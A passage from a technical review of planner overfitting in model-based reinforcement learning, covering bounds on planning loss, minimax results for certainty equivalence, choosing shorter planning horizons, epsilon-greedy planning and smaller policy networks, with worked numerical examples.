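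Policy counts are also used beyond single planning problems. *POMRL* (2022) applies the bound to a series of related tasks. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2023) considers an agent that knows the transition model and infers the rewards from an expert's behaviour. Its bound has the same two-part structure, with the number of expert examples in place of n. But the argument also relies on the number of possible policies growing with the discount factor, which is doubtful under the paper's definition. That definition allows any reward function with a single highest-reward action in each state. A reward of 1 for following a given policy and 0 for deviating from it meets that condition and makes the policy optimal at every discount factor. The count would then be the same at every discount factor. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by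 fixing the rewards.

### Putting numbers into the bound

With rewards between 0 and 1 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, no policy can lose more than 100. The table gives both terms of Theorem 2 for 10 states, 2 actions, 20 samples per pair and δ = 0.05. The estimation term appears twice, once as if the planner had a single candidate policy and once for all 1,024.

| Planning discount factor | Horizon term | Estimation term, 1 policy | Estimation term, 1,024 policies |
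|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 98 | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 82 | 117 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 8,200 | 11,700 |

At 0.9, with the 256 policies of Theorem 1, the bound is 90 + 111 = 201, twice the largest possible loss. For a problem of this size, the planning losses that Jiang and colleagues plotted were between 0 and 5, with at most about 25 observations per pair.

The table also shows how little the policy count contributes. Going from 1 policy to 1,024 raises the estimation term by only 43%, because the count is inside a logarithm and a square root. Going from a discount factor of 0 to 0.99 raises it 10,000-fold through the factor 1/(1 − γ_plan)², which also appears in the simulation lemma and does not depend on the number of policies. Replacing |Π(γ_plan)| with 1,024 at every discount factor would barely change the shape of the bound. The theorem therefore supports shorter horizons,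 but it is weak evidence that they help *because* they leave fewer policies to choose from.

If L is treated as a constant, the bound is lowest at a planning horizon of √(n/8L), so four times as much data doubles the best horizon. With R_max = 1, the bound at that point equals the evaluation horizon minus half the planning horizon. When this planning horizon is shorter than the evaluation horizon, the bound is therefore at least half the maximum loss.

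Arumugam and colleagues plotted the bound for the random problems and report that it is lowest at a planning discount factor of 0 with fewer than 50,000 samples, and at the full 0.99 with more than 900,000. The formula roughly matches the 900,000 threshold but not the 50,000 one. At 50,000 samples per pair, the formula gives a bound of about 87 at a discount factor of 0.96 and 99 at 0. With δ = 0.05, the bound is lowest at 0 only with fewer than roughly 100 samples per pair.

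This correction doesn't change their broader conclusion that real planning losses are U-shaped at much smaller sample sizes than the bound is. When they repeated the experiment of Jiang and colleagues with an average of 2.5 to 25 observations per pair, intermediate discount factors gave the lowest losses. The bound is lowest at a discount factor of 0 for all of these data sets, so a designer who followed it would ignore future rewards entirely and get a higher loss than necessary.

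### Possible policies and likely ones

Arumugam and colleagues also estimated how fast the number of policies grows with the discount factor γ. They fixed a reward function with 10 states and 2 actions, drew random transition models and recorded each new optimal policy, stopping when 5,000 draws in a row had produced no new ones. The count rose smoothly, roughly following 11e^γ − 10, which gives 1 policy at γ = 0, 17 at 0.9 and about 20 at 0.99. The theorem guarantees at least 256 policies for γ close enough to 1.

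The two figures measure different things. Theorem 1 counts a policy if any transition model makes it optimal, and its proof uses models in which one wrong action traps the agent forever. The random models spread each action's outcomes over five states, so most actions lead to similar futures and the immediate reward often determines which is best. Such a sample never includes models like those in the proof. The procedure may also have missed some policies that are optimal only for rare models. And since it ran value iteration for just 10 passes, it counted only about 10 steps of future reward, even at a discount factor of 0.99.

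The smaller count is probably more relevant to planner overfitting. A planner chooses between policies that are optimal for models it could plausibly estimate from data, and on these problems there seem to be dozens of them at most. The theorem's exponential count overstates how many policies the planner might choose. Restricting the policy class can still help when each of those policies is based on noisy estimates.

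### Certainty equivalence is optimal in the worst case

A separate line of research seems to contradict the case for restricting the planner. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarizes it as showing that model-based reinforcement learning is statistically optimal. That research studies plain certainty-equivalence planning at the full discount factor.

The main result comes from Agarwal, Kakade and Yang (2019), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal*. They assume a simulator that supplies N transitions for every state-action pair. For rewards between 0 and 1 and any ε up to 1/√(1 − γ), the optimal policy of the estimated model loses at most ε, with high probability, once N is on the order of

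1 / ((1 − γ)³ ε²)

times a logarithm. This matches the lower bound by Azar and colleagues, at least for ε up to 1. "Minimax optimal" means that on the hardest problems of a given size, no other method can manage with substantially fewer samples. The result holds for any algorithm that solves the estimated model accurately enough.

Agarwal and colleagues faced the same difficulty that arises in Theorem 2, where the planner's policy depends on the data used to judge it. A union bound over all |A|^|S| policies requires many samples in large problems. The logarithm of that number is proportional to |S|, so the total number of samples would grow with the square of the number of states.

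Their proof alters the estimated model one state at a time. It makes a state s a dead end, where the agent stays forever and earns a fixed total of u. The optimal values of the altered model no longer depend on the transitions sampled in s, so the proof can compare those transitions with the true probabilities as if the values were fixed in advance. If u equals the optimal value of s in the estimated model, the alteration leaves all the optimal values unchanged. That number isn't known beforehand, but a grid of about 1/(1 − γ)² candidates contains one close enough. At a discount factor of 0.99, the union bound covers 10,000 values for each state-action pair, regardless of the number of states. A union bound over deterministic policies would have to cover more than 10³⁰ of them in a problem with 100 states and 2 actions.

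The rest of the improvement comes from bounding the variance more tightly. Theorem 2 allows for the largest possible fluctuation at every step, but the total discounted reward always lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), which limits the total fluctuation across steps. Using this limit reduces the error bound by a factor of √(1/(1 − γ)), which is 10 at a discount factor of 0.99.

Li, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking the Sample Size Barrier in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, extended the guarantee to every ε up to the maximum of 1/(1 − γ), but only for two modified versions of the plain method. One adds a tiny random amount to each reward before planning. The other goes through the actions in numbered order and takes the first within a small random margin of the best. Both changes separate near-ties and are far too small to act as regularisation. For tasks with a fixed number of steps,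 plain planning was enough. Zurek and Chen (2024), in *The Plug-in Approach for Average-Reward and Discounted MDPs*, then proved the full-range result for discounted problems without any such change.

### Reconciling the two kinds of result

With plenty of data, the sharper analysis weakens Theorem 2's support for a shorter planning horizon. With 100,000 samples per pair and an evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the bound in Theorem 2, using the policy count of Arumugam and colleagues, is lowest at a horizon of about 36 steps, where it guarantees a loss of at most 82. The rate proved by Agarwal and colleagues gives a loss of about 3 at the full horizon. That figure omits a constant and a logarithm, which would together have to raise it by a factor of 26 to reach 82. In this range, the apparent advantage of a shorter horizon may come only from a loose bound, since the horizon that minimizes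 an upper bound need not minimize the actual loss.

The minimax optimality of certainty equivalence is not a reason to avoid regularisation when data are scarce. Li and colleagues point out that with fewer than about 1/(1 − γ) samples per state-action pair, no method can guarantee a policy better than a random guess. Below that threshold, certainty equivalence is optimal only in the sense that every method fails on the hardest problems. For a discount factor of 0.99, the threshold is about 100 samples per pair, and the experiments with U-shaped planning losses had at most a quarter of that.

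No minimax theorem rules out a planner with a lower discount factor beating certainty equivalence on nearly all ordinary problems, such as those in the experiments, while doing much worse on a few difficult ones. But Theorem 2 doesn't show that this happens. Bounds that use the structure of the environment come closer to explaining when a short horizon is harmless.

Theorem 2, like the minimax results, assumes the same number of samples, n, for every state-action pair. If a data set has no samples of some pair, n is zero for that pair and neither result gives a guarantee.

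### Replacing the policy count with the spread of values

Recent work replaces the number of policies with a property of the environment and of the chosen policy. The span of a value function is the difference between its highest and lowest value over all states. It is small if the agent can quickly recover from a bad state, even when the discount factor is close to 1. Zurek and Chen prove that the loss of certainty-equivalence planning is at most on the order of

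(1 / (1 − γ)) × √( (span of V⋆ + span of V̂ + 1) / n )

up to logarithms, where V⋆ holds the true optimal values and V̂ the estimated values of the chosen policy. In an environment where recovery is easy, this can be far smaller than the worst-case rate.

The span of V̂ matters because it can be large by chance even when the true span is small. Zurek and Chen construct problems with only 2 states and 2 actions where this happens. For any n above 10, there is such a problem on which certainty equivalence fails in at least one data set in 25. Its policy then earns on average at least 0.2 less per step in the long run than the best policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. With 20 samples per pair and a planning horizon of 400 steps, the discounted loss is at least 80. A planner that knew the true span could choose a shorter horizon and find a near-optimal policy. This is a proven case of planner overfitting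 that a shorter horizon fixes, with equal amounts of data for every pair. The case is artificial, because the problem has to change with n.

In practice, nobody knows the true span. Zurek and Chen show that a horizon of roughly √n works without that knowledge, though less efficiently. The horizon that minimises Theorem 2 grows at the same rate. Four months later, Zurek and Chen (2025), in *Span-Agnostic Optimal Sample Complexity and Oracle Inequalities for Average-Reward RL*, reached the optimal rate by letting the data set the horizon. Their algorithm tries horizons between √n and n, each about twice as long as the one before. For each horizon, it solves the estimated model and computes a cautious estimate of the resulting average reward:

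estimated average reward − α × √( (span of the estimated values + 1) / n )

leaving out some small corrections. It then keeps the policy with the highest result. A long horizon has to improve the estimated reward by enough to make up for any increase in span.

Zurek and Chen also propose applying the penalty to individual policies instead of horizons. The planner can then choose a slightly worse policy with a much smaller span, because it can estimate that policy's value more reliably. This resembles the original idea of favouring simple policies, but "simple" now describes how much a policy's value varies between states, and the number of alternatives no longer matters. They find that guaranteeing accurate estimates for all policies at once would still introduce an extra factor of √|S| in the error.

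The formulas are impractical for small data sets. The multiplier α is 96 times a slowly growing function of n. For 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, the penalty exceeds the highest possible average reward until there are about 18 million samples per state-action pair. A designer could use a much smaller α but would lose the guarantee.

*Mixing Regularization for Average-Reward Q-Learning and Q-Planning* (Roger, Qian and colleagues, 2026) also avoids counting policies. It penalises policies for differing from a reference policy under which the effect of the starting state soon fades. A stronger penalty makes the algorithms converge faster but moves the solution further from the true optimum, much as a lower discount factor does. The paper's sample guarantees concern the distance to the penalised solution, and a separate bound covers that solution's distance from the true optimum. The algorithms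 draw fresh transitions as they run, so these results don't directly measure how much the penalty would reduce overfitting to a fixed data set.

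## Shorter planning horizons: evidence, limits and how to choose one

The bounds on planning loss suggest that a planner with little data should plan over a shorter horizon than the task requires, but they are too loose to show how much shorter or what the agent would gain. Answering those questions takes experiments, and an early one did not use an estimated transition model.

### Tetris with a lower discount factor

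Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, trained a program to play Tetris. Tetris has too many possible boards to store a value for each, so the program estimated a board's value as a weighted sum of a few standard features and improved the weights by repeated Bellman updates. A completed line counts the same whenever it happens, so the evaluation discount factor is 1. The program removed about 4,000 lines per game with a planning discount factor of 1 and slightly more than 20,000 with planning discount factors between 0.84 and 0.88. The best earlier programs of this type averaged about 6,000.

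The rules of Tetris are exact, so the errors came from squeezing the value function into a few features and had nothing to do with scarce data. The trade-off has the same form, though. Petrik and Scherrer's bound on the loss adds an approximation term to the horizon term that later appeared in Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues. If each update is off by at most ε times the highest possible value, the approximation term is

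2 γ_plan ε R_max / (1 − γ_plan)³

With ε = 0.01, R_max = 10 and an evaluation discount factor of 0.9, no policy can lose more than 100. The bound on this loss is 180 when the planning discount factor is also 0.9, and it reaches its minimum of about 69 when the planning discount factor is 0.77.

Petrik and Scherrer did not think this explained their result. They showed that the true approximation error can grow no faster than 1/(1 − γ_plan), so the cubic term is far too large for long horizons. Their alternative explanation was that rewards in Tetris are sparse. A piece has 4 squares and the board is 10 squares wide, so completing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, but the approximation adds an error at every step. Lowering the discount factor should then remove more error than reward.

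This second explanation is also quantitatively weak. In the paper's example with a true discount factor of 0.99, it predicts a benefit only if the approximation error is at least about 40. That is as large as the best possible score, since a player who completes a line every 2.5 pieces forever would earn a discounted total of about 40. Neither bound accounts for the fivefold improvement, although the observation itself is solid.

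### How the best horizon grows with the data

Jiang and colleagues tested the idea on models estimated from data. They drew 1,000 problems from their Random-MDP distribution. For each problem, they generated 1,000 data sets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories). Each trajectory started in a random state and followed random actions for 10 steps. They then planned with eleven discount factors from 0 to 0.99 and recorded which gave the lowest planning loss.

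The best planning discount factor averaged a little over 0.4 for the smallest data sets and roughly 0.65 for the largest. These values correspond to planning horizons of about two to three steps, on a task with an evaluation horizon of 100 steps. The best discount factor was also positively correlated with the amount of data within almost all of the 1,000 individual problems.

These averages show the direction of the effect more reliably than its size. In such a small problem, several discount factors often lead to the same policy, and the researchers broke ties at random. If all eleven candidates tied, the random choice would average 0.5, so ties pull the average towards the middle of the range. The U-shaped loss curves don't have this weakness. For a typical problem, the discount factor with the lowest loss was below 0.99 for every data size and increased as the data grew.

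A second experiment, on RockSample, limited computation instead of data. In this standard test problem, a rover moves around a grid and decides which rocks to sample without knowing which are valuable. The planner had an accurate simulator, but the problem had too many possible situations to solve exactly. It used UCT, an algorithm that simulates many trajectories from the current situation and concentrates on the actions that have done well so far. The search tree it builds is in effect a rough local model, which becomes more accurate with more trajectories.

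Jiang and colleagues varied the maximum length, or depth, of these trajectories up to about 20 steps, although whole episodes last hundreds of steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 trajectories per decision, an intermediate depth always gave the highest reward, and the best depth increased with the number of trajectories. They retuned UCT's exploration setting for every depth, so a badly chosen setting is unlikely to explain the result. They limited depth with a hard cut-off rather than a discount factor, which suggests that the benefit does not depend on exactly how the planner ignores the distant future.

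### What a short horizon costs

Random problems are forgiving. Each action can lead to half of the states, and every step pays some reward, so a planner that looks two steps ahead misses little. Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016), in *On Structural Properties of MDPs That Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, asked which properties of an environment make a short horizon cheap when the model is exact. Two of them appear in this bound:

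loss ≤ (d/2) κ (γ_eval − γ_plan) / [ (1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ_eval(1 − d/2)) ]

The value-function variation, κ, is the span of the optimal values at the planning discount factor. The action variation, d, measures how much the choice of action can change the next-state probabilities. For each pair of actions in the same state, the absolute differences between their probabilities are summed over all next states, and d is the largest such sum across all states and pairs. It ranges from 0, when actions don't affect the next state, to 2, when two actions in some state can never lead to the same next state.

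In the machine example, a machine run gently always keeps working, and one run hard keeps working with probability 0.8, so d is 0.4. With a planning discount factor of 0.8, a working machine has a value of 2.78 and a broken one has a value of 0, so κ is 2.78. The bound is 1.98, compared with an actual loss of 1.43. The horizon term of Theorem 2, which does not depend on the structure of the environment, is 5.

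If d is zero, a planner can ignore the future without choosing worse actions. Planning with the full discount factor has no benefit in this case and can lead to worse ones, because a model estimated from few samples will show differences between the actions' consequences that don't exist, and the planner will act on them. *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability* (Lefebvre and Durand, 2025) gives the example of a recommender system whose current recommendations don't affect the outcome of later ones.

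Beyond a certain point, a longer horizon brings no benefit even with a perfect model. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, the optimal policy stops changing once the discount factor exceeds some value below 1. Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, call this value the Blackwell discount factor and prove an upper limit on it that holds without assumptions about the problem's structure. For the machine, the Blackwell discount factor is 0.83, or a horizon of six steps, so planning with the true breakdown probability gains nothing from a longer horizon.

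If hard running breaks the machine with probability p in the estimated model, the planner chooses gentle running only when the planning discount factor is above 1/(1 + p). The ten-step log gave p = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.91, just above the evaluation discount factor of 0.9. Shortening the horizon therefore can't correct the planner's mistake, but lengthening it slightly would. Shortening does help in the example with ten risky actions, where the model overestimates a future gain. A short horizon reduces the effect of overestimated future gains, but it also makes the planner give even less weight to future losses that the model already underestimates.

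The loss in value also need not rise steadily as the horizon shrinks. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a fork where the left branch is optimal for very small and very large discount factors, and the right branch is optimal in between. This happens, for instance, if the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 8 after ten steps, while the right branch gives 3 after two steps.

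| Planning discount factor | Value of left | Value of right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.75 | left |
| 0.75 | 1.45 | 1.69 | right |
| 0.9 | 3.79 | 2.43 | left |

If the evaluation discount factor is 0.9, planning with 0.5 causes no loss, while planning with 0.75 causes a loss of 1.36. It is therefore better to tune the discount factor by trying values across the whole range, since small adjustments from one starting point may get stuck at a worse value.

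Lefebvre and Durand combined these ideas into a bound for estimated models. Let γ_B be the Blackwell discount factor, by which they also judge the policies. Then

planning loss ≤ κ (γ_B − γ_plan) / (1 − γ_B) × [ f(d₁) + f(d₂) ] + e (1 − γ_plan) / (1 − γ_B)

where f(d) = (d/2) / (1 − γ_B(1 − d/2)). Both d₁ and d₂ are versions of the action variation that ignore states where the policies under comparison agree. For d₁, the comparison is between the short-horizon and the Blackwell-optimal policy, both for the true environment. For d₂, it is between the short-horizon policies for the true environment and for the estimated model. The last quantity, e, is the loss due to the estimated model when the planning discount factor also serves for evaluation.

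On random problems, the new bound was tighter than that of Jiang and colleagues in roughly 80% of cases or more, for every discount factor and sample size that Lefebvre and Durand plotted. But the comparison makes the new bound look better than it is, because Theorem 2 predicts the loss from model errors using only the number of samples, whereas the new bound takes that loss, e, as given. Calculating e requires the true environment, and Lefebvre and Durand acknowledge that calculating the bound as a whole does too. The bound helps to explain which environments tolerate a short horizon, but a designer can't use it to choose the horizon.

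### When the agent cannot see the whole state

Most practical agents don't observe the full state. A robot has noisy sensors, and a doctor sees test results rather than the disease. Lefebvre and Durand argue that this makes short horizons more attractive. An agent that can't tell several states apart has to plan with the average of their transition probabilities, and averaging makes actions look more alike. They prove that averaging never increases the action variation. The value-function variation usually falls, but in their experiments it sometimes rose at high discount factors.

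They tested this on 10,000 random problems with 10 states, 2 actions and 3 possible next states per action. They grouped the states into 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 observations, and the agent saw only which group its current state was in. The typical Blackwell discount factor fell as the number of observations fell. With a single observation it is zero, because every action leads to the same view and the agent can simply take the action with the highest immediate reward. The average loss from a short horizon also fell, but even with every state visible it was never more than about 4% of the optimal value.

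The experiment's agents also have no memory, so they can't benefit from gathering information, which is the main reason to plan ahead when the state is hidden. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) studies agents that can, comparing an ordinary planner with one that also values observations for reducing its uncertainty. At a discount factor of 0.99, the second planner's success rate was 7 percentage points higher on a diagnosis task and 22 points higher on a bandit task, where the agent has to find out which option gives the highest reward. At 0.9, both advantages disappeared because the horizon was shorter than the series of observations needed to identify the hidden state. On a third task, where one kind of observation was enough, both planners succeeded at least 99% of the time at every discount factor.

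Lefebvre and Durand's last experiment used CartPole, a simulated task in which the agent must keep a pole upright on a moving cart and earns a reward of 1 per step for up to 500 steps. They trained ten agents for each of five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise, using PPO, an algorithm that improves a policy directly from experience. Without noise, the highest discount factor, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise, some lower values did better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. The result fits their theory, but it is weak evidence about planner overfitting in particular, because PPO doesn't plan on an estimated transition model and a lower discount factor also makes its learning signal less noisy.

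### Rewards beyond the horizon

A short horizon can also make a policy much worse. Suppose an agent can collect a reward of 1 now and stop, or walk down a corridor for 50 steps to a reward of 100. At the evaluation discount factor of 0.99, the distant reward is worth 60.5. At a planning discount factor of 0.9, it is worth only 0.52, so the planner takes the immediate reward and loses 59.5 in value under the evaluation discount factor. The same happens at any planning discount factor below about 0.91, even with a perfect model of the corridor.

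If each step in the corridor always has the same result, even very little data gives an exact transition model. With a short horizon, the agent would then lose almost all of its reward, even though the model has no errors to guard against. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) therefore rules out lowering the discount factor for tasks where an agent has to reach a distant goal with few rewards on the way.

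This does not contradict Petrik and Scherrer, who thought that sparse rewards were the reason for the improvement in Tetris, because "sparse" there means a line every 2.5 pieces, well within a horizon of six to eight moves. A short horizon fails when the rewards that distinguish a good policy from a bad one arrive after it ends. The random problems give a reward at every step, so they can't reveal this kind of failure.

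### Choosing a horizon by cross-validation

Since the best horizon depends on both the environment and the data, Jiang and colleagues proposed choosing it by cross-validation, the usual way to tune settings in supervised learning. Their three-fold version works as follows:

1. Split the recorded transitions at random into three equal parts.
2. Fit a training model to two parts and a validation model to the third.
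3. For each candidate discount factor, compute the best policy for the training model and find its value on the validation model at the evaluation discount factor.
4. Repeat with each part as the validation set, and keep the candidate with the highest average value.

They compared cross-validation with fixed discount factors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99 on 10,000 random problems. The low values did relatively badly when there was plenty of data, and the high ones did relatively badly when there was little. Cross-validation came close to the best of the three at every data size. It is the most practical method here for problems like these because it doesn't require knowing in advance how much data is enough.

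Validation has a bias, however, of the kind Mannor and colleagues found even for policies fixed in advance. A validation model built from few transitions makes the environment look less random than it is, and Jiang and colleagues warn that this can favour a short-sighted policy.

A more basic problem is that when data are sparse enough to need a short horizon, there is hardly enough to set some aside for validation. Cross-validation eases this by using every transition for both training and validation in turn, but each model is still built from less data. With five trajectories, a third of the data is about 17 transitions, for 20 state-action pairs. If all pairs were equally likely to occur, about two in five would be missing from the validation model, and their evaluation would depend entirely on the default values the designer chose for unseen pairs. The training models are also less accurate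 than a model fitted to all the data, so the selected horizon may be slightly too short. Cross-validation still did well on random problems, perhaps partly because neighbouring discount factors perform similarly there.

Before tuning the discount factor, it helps to know whether lowering it is likely to improve results. According to *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, a lower discount factor helps most when data are limited and spread evenly over the states, and when the agent that collected them moved slowly between parts of the environment. Recorded data are often spread unevenly.

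The discount factor may also appear in more than one place in an algorithm. Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, studied agents that learn to copy an expert from recorded data. They proved a bound with the familiar trade-off between a horizon term and a model-error term. But lowering the discount factor in two existing algorithms, DemoDICE and SMODICE, only worsened performance on a simulated hopping robot.

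The problem was how these algorithms measure similarity to the expert. Their objective discounts later states, but the classifier that supplies the reward gives all recorded states equal weight. The mismatch is negligible when the discount factor is close to 1 and the recordings are long, and it grows as the discount factor falls. After Ahn and colleagues corrected the mismatch, tuning the discount factor gave better results than earlier methods with explicit regularisation. An attempt to shorten the horizon may therefore fail because of a flaw in the algorithm.

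### Lengthening the horizon across related tasks

If better models support longer horizons, an agent that faces a series of similar tasks should be able to look further ahead as it gains experience. *POMRL* puts this into practice. All its tasks share the same states, actions and known rewards, while their transition probabilities differ slightly around a common average. For each new task, the agent receives m sampled transitions per state-action pair and combines two estimates:

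estimated model = α × (average model from earlier tasks) + (1 − α) × (counts from the current task)

The weight on earlier tasks is α = 1 / (σ²(1 + 1/t)m + 1), where t is the number of the task, m is the amount of data from the current task, and σ limits how far any task's transition probabilities can lie from the common average. More data from the current task lowers α, and greater similarity between the tasks (a smaller σ) raises it. Since designers rarely know σ, a second version of the algorithm estimates it as tasks arrive. This version performs worse at first but catches up after more tasks.

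The main experiment used 15 closely related tasks, each a random problem with 10 states, 2 actions and five samples per state-action pair. The best planning discount factor rose from below 0.5 in the first tasks to above 0.7 by the end, and the planning loss fell. With σ at 0.01, as in this experiment, the formula puts about 99.9% of the weight on earlier tasks, so the agent is almost pooling its data. By the last task it has up to 75 samples per pair instead of 5. The horizon probably grew mostly because of the data-size effect that Jiang and colleagues had found, with the extra data coming from other tasks. When the tasks had little in common, the best discount factor stayed around 0.5, and the shared model barely helped but did no harm.

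To find these best values, the researchers had to compare losses in the true environment, which a real agent can't do. They therefore tested two rules for setting the horizon in advance. The first, adapted from earlier work on agents that never stop learning, makes the planning horizon equal to the fifth root of an effective sample size. That is cautious, since doubling the horizon takes 32 times as much data. The second starts from a simplified version of the paper's bound on planning loss, which is lowest at

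γ_plan = (1 − C) / (1 + C)

where C shrinks as tasks accumulate, and then adds a constant between 0.25 and 0.5. The paper replaces the formula with 1 when C is below one half, but that appears to be a mistake, because the simplified bound has its minimum at the value above for every C between 0 and 1.

Across 600 runs, both rules did far better than planning with the full discount factor of 0.99 and about as well as the best fixed discount factor, which the researchers could identify only in hindsight. The second rule had an advantage because the range for its added constant came from the best discount factors observed on the same kind of problem. A designer with a new task would have to guess that range. The method also needs a simulator that supplies samples of every state-action pair at the start of each task, and it has been developed only for problems small enough to represent in a table.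 The researchers describe adjusting the planning horizon during learning as an open problem.

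## Planning over randomised or simpler policies

A lower planning discount factor restricts the policy class indirectly. Arumugam and colleagues tried two ways to restrict it directly: making the planner allow for random actions and limiting how complicated a policy can be.

### Planning as if some actions will be random

An ε-greedy policy follows a fixed rule most of the time, but with probability ε it picks an action uniformly at random. Agents often act this way to explore. Arumugam and colleagues use the idea for planning: the planner looks for the rule with the highest estimated value if a fraction ε of the choices will be random. Their intuition is that noise makes it harder to tailor a policy to the errors of the estimated model. The Bellman equation becomes

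Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ Σ T̂(s, a, s′) [ (1 − ε) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) + (ε/|A|) Σ Q(s′, a′) ]

where the first sum runs over next states s′ and the second over actions a′. Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a now and acting ε-greedily afterwards. *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026) uses the same recursion for consumers who really do choose at random some of the time, and whose present choices should therefore allow for their future mistakes.

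Solving this equation is not the same as finding the ordinary optimal policy and adding noise to it. Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 1 by a bridge or by a road. The bridge takes two steps, and at each step one of the two available actions leads over the edge and ends the task with nothing. The road takes four steps, and both actions always lead forward. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two routes have these values at the fork:

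| | Bridge | Road |
|---|---|---|
| No random actions | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| ε = 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

An ordinary planner chooses the bridge, and adding noise afterwards gives the agent a 20% chance of falling off at each step. A planner that accounts for the noise chooses the road. *Exploration Conscious Reinforcement Learning Revisited* (Shani, Efroni and Mannor, 2018) makes the same point with an agent that has to walk past a cliff.

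As Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) explain in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, the planner adds noise only when scoring deterministic policies, and the agent executes the best-scoring one without noise. Shani and colleagues prove that removing the noise never lowers the policy's value in the environment the planner optimised for. Here that is the estimated model, so the proof gives no guarantee for the true environment. The proof also does not extend to robots that explore by adding Gaussian noise to continuous actions, where reducing the noise can make the policy worse.

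If the bridge is as safe as the model predicts, the agent loses 0.15 by avoiding it. But suppose the correct action on the bridge really fails 20% of the time and the data happen to contain no such failure. The bridge is then worth 0.52, and the road is the better choice. Planning with imagined random actions leads the agent to take the road even though the data don't show the hazard.

### What the restriction costs

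Arumugam and colleagues bound the value lost by having to act ε-greedily, even with a perfect model. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max, the loss is at most

R_max · ε / ( (1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − ε)) )

The proof compares the optimal policy with a noisy version that chooses randomly with probability ε at each step. The noisy version makes no random choice in its first t steps with probability (1 − ε)^t, in which case it does as well as the optimal policy up to that point. The proof treats any reward after a random choice as zero. Adding up the discounted rewards this leaves out gives the formula.

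With R_max = 1, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 91.7, although no policy can be worth more than 100. Even ε = 0.01 gives a bound of 50. The bounds are this high because the proof assumes that the agent never recovers from a random action. Shani and colleagues replace this assumption with L, the most that an agent can lose, in any state, by acting at random once and then optimally. The total loss is then at most εL/(1 − γ). If one random action never loses more than 0.5, this bound is 5 with ε = 0.1, instead of 91.7. If a random action can send the agent over a cliff, L is large and the total loss may be too.

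Both results apply to policies that keep their noise when executed. The general bound for restricted policy classes has the same limitation, because a policy executed without noise is no longer in the ε-greedy class. The theory therefore gives a reason to try the method but doesn't cover it as people use it, with the noise removed at execution.

### Random problems, and the link to the horizon

Arumugam and colleagues tested ε-greedy planning on the same random 10-state problems they had used for the discount factor, with values of ε from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. An intermediate ε gave the lowest planning loss, and the best ε fell as the amount of data grew. They also found gradually fewer different optimal policies as ε rose. The curves of loss against ε were nearly a mirror image of those for the discount factor.

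Their suggested explanation is that a series of random actions makes later states less predictable, so those states carry less weight in the plan. Epsilon-greedy planning might then be just another way of shortening the horizon. The bound on the loss fits this idea, since it is almost identical to the horizon term in Theorem 2 of Jiang and colleagues, which is 90.8 in the example above for a planning discount factor of γ(1 − ε). But the two match because the proof ignores all rewards after the first random action, as if the task had ended there.

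Part of the mirror image may also come from the experiment's design. As described, the experiment randomised only the transitions. With probability ε, the next state came from a random action, but the reward still came from the intended one. At ε = 1, every action therefore gives the same distribution of next states, so the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, as it does at a discount factor of 0. Under the Bellman equation above, the planner at ε = 1 still uses the estimated transitions to choose the current action, and treats only later actions as random.

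Outside random problems, the two methods can have different effects. Lowering the discount factor never moves the agent from the bridge to the road, because the bridge is shorter and discounting favours it even more. In the earlier example with ten risky actions, a lower discount factor protects the agent, but random actions have no effect because the agent makes only one decision and has no later choices to randomise. Neither method corrects the mistake about the machine that breaks down. On the estimated model, the machine's value rises with the share of steps on which it runs hard, so the planner still chooses to run it hard at any ε below 1.

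Rathnam and colleagues found some experimental evidence for the difference when they compared the methods on Cliff Walk, a small grid where falling off the cliff gives a reward of −100 and every other move gives −1. When random actions had generated the data, ε-greedy planning had the lowest loss. When some of the actions came from the optimal policy, a different method did best. This may be because such data contain few examples of the other actions, and ε-greedy planning relies on estimates of where those actions lead. Arumugam and colleagues left open whether tuning ε and the discount factor together would beat tuning one alone. The examples of the bridge and the ten risky actions suggest that it could, at least in tasks with both kinds of trap.

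### Smaller policy networks

When a neural network represents the policy, its size limits which policies the planner can find. Arumugam and colleagues tested this on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land gently in a target area. Eight numbers describe its state, and it can fire one of three thrusters or none. The researchers collected 40,000 episodes of 200 steps from an agent that was learning the task, and trained a network with two hidden layers of 32 units to predict the next state. They then trained policies on this model with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Each policy network had a single hidden layer with between 1 and 2,000 units.

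Averaged over 40 runs, performance on the learned model kept improving as the hidden layer grew, but performance in the real environment fell after about 250 units, which is the pattern of planner overfitting.

Scarce data were probably not the cause, though. The model was trained on up to 8 million transitions and had only about 1,700 weights, roughly half as many as a policy network with 250 hidden units. Its errors more likely came from its small size, or from states the data-collecting agent seldom visited. Wider policy networks may also learn faster, so they may have done worse because training fitted them more closely to the model, rather than because they could represent more policies. In that case, stopping training early might work as well as using a smaller network. The 40 runs make the curve less noisy, but they don't show whether another task, model or training algorithm would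 produce the same curve.

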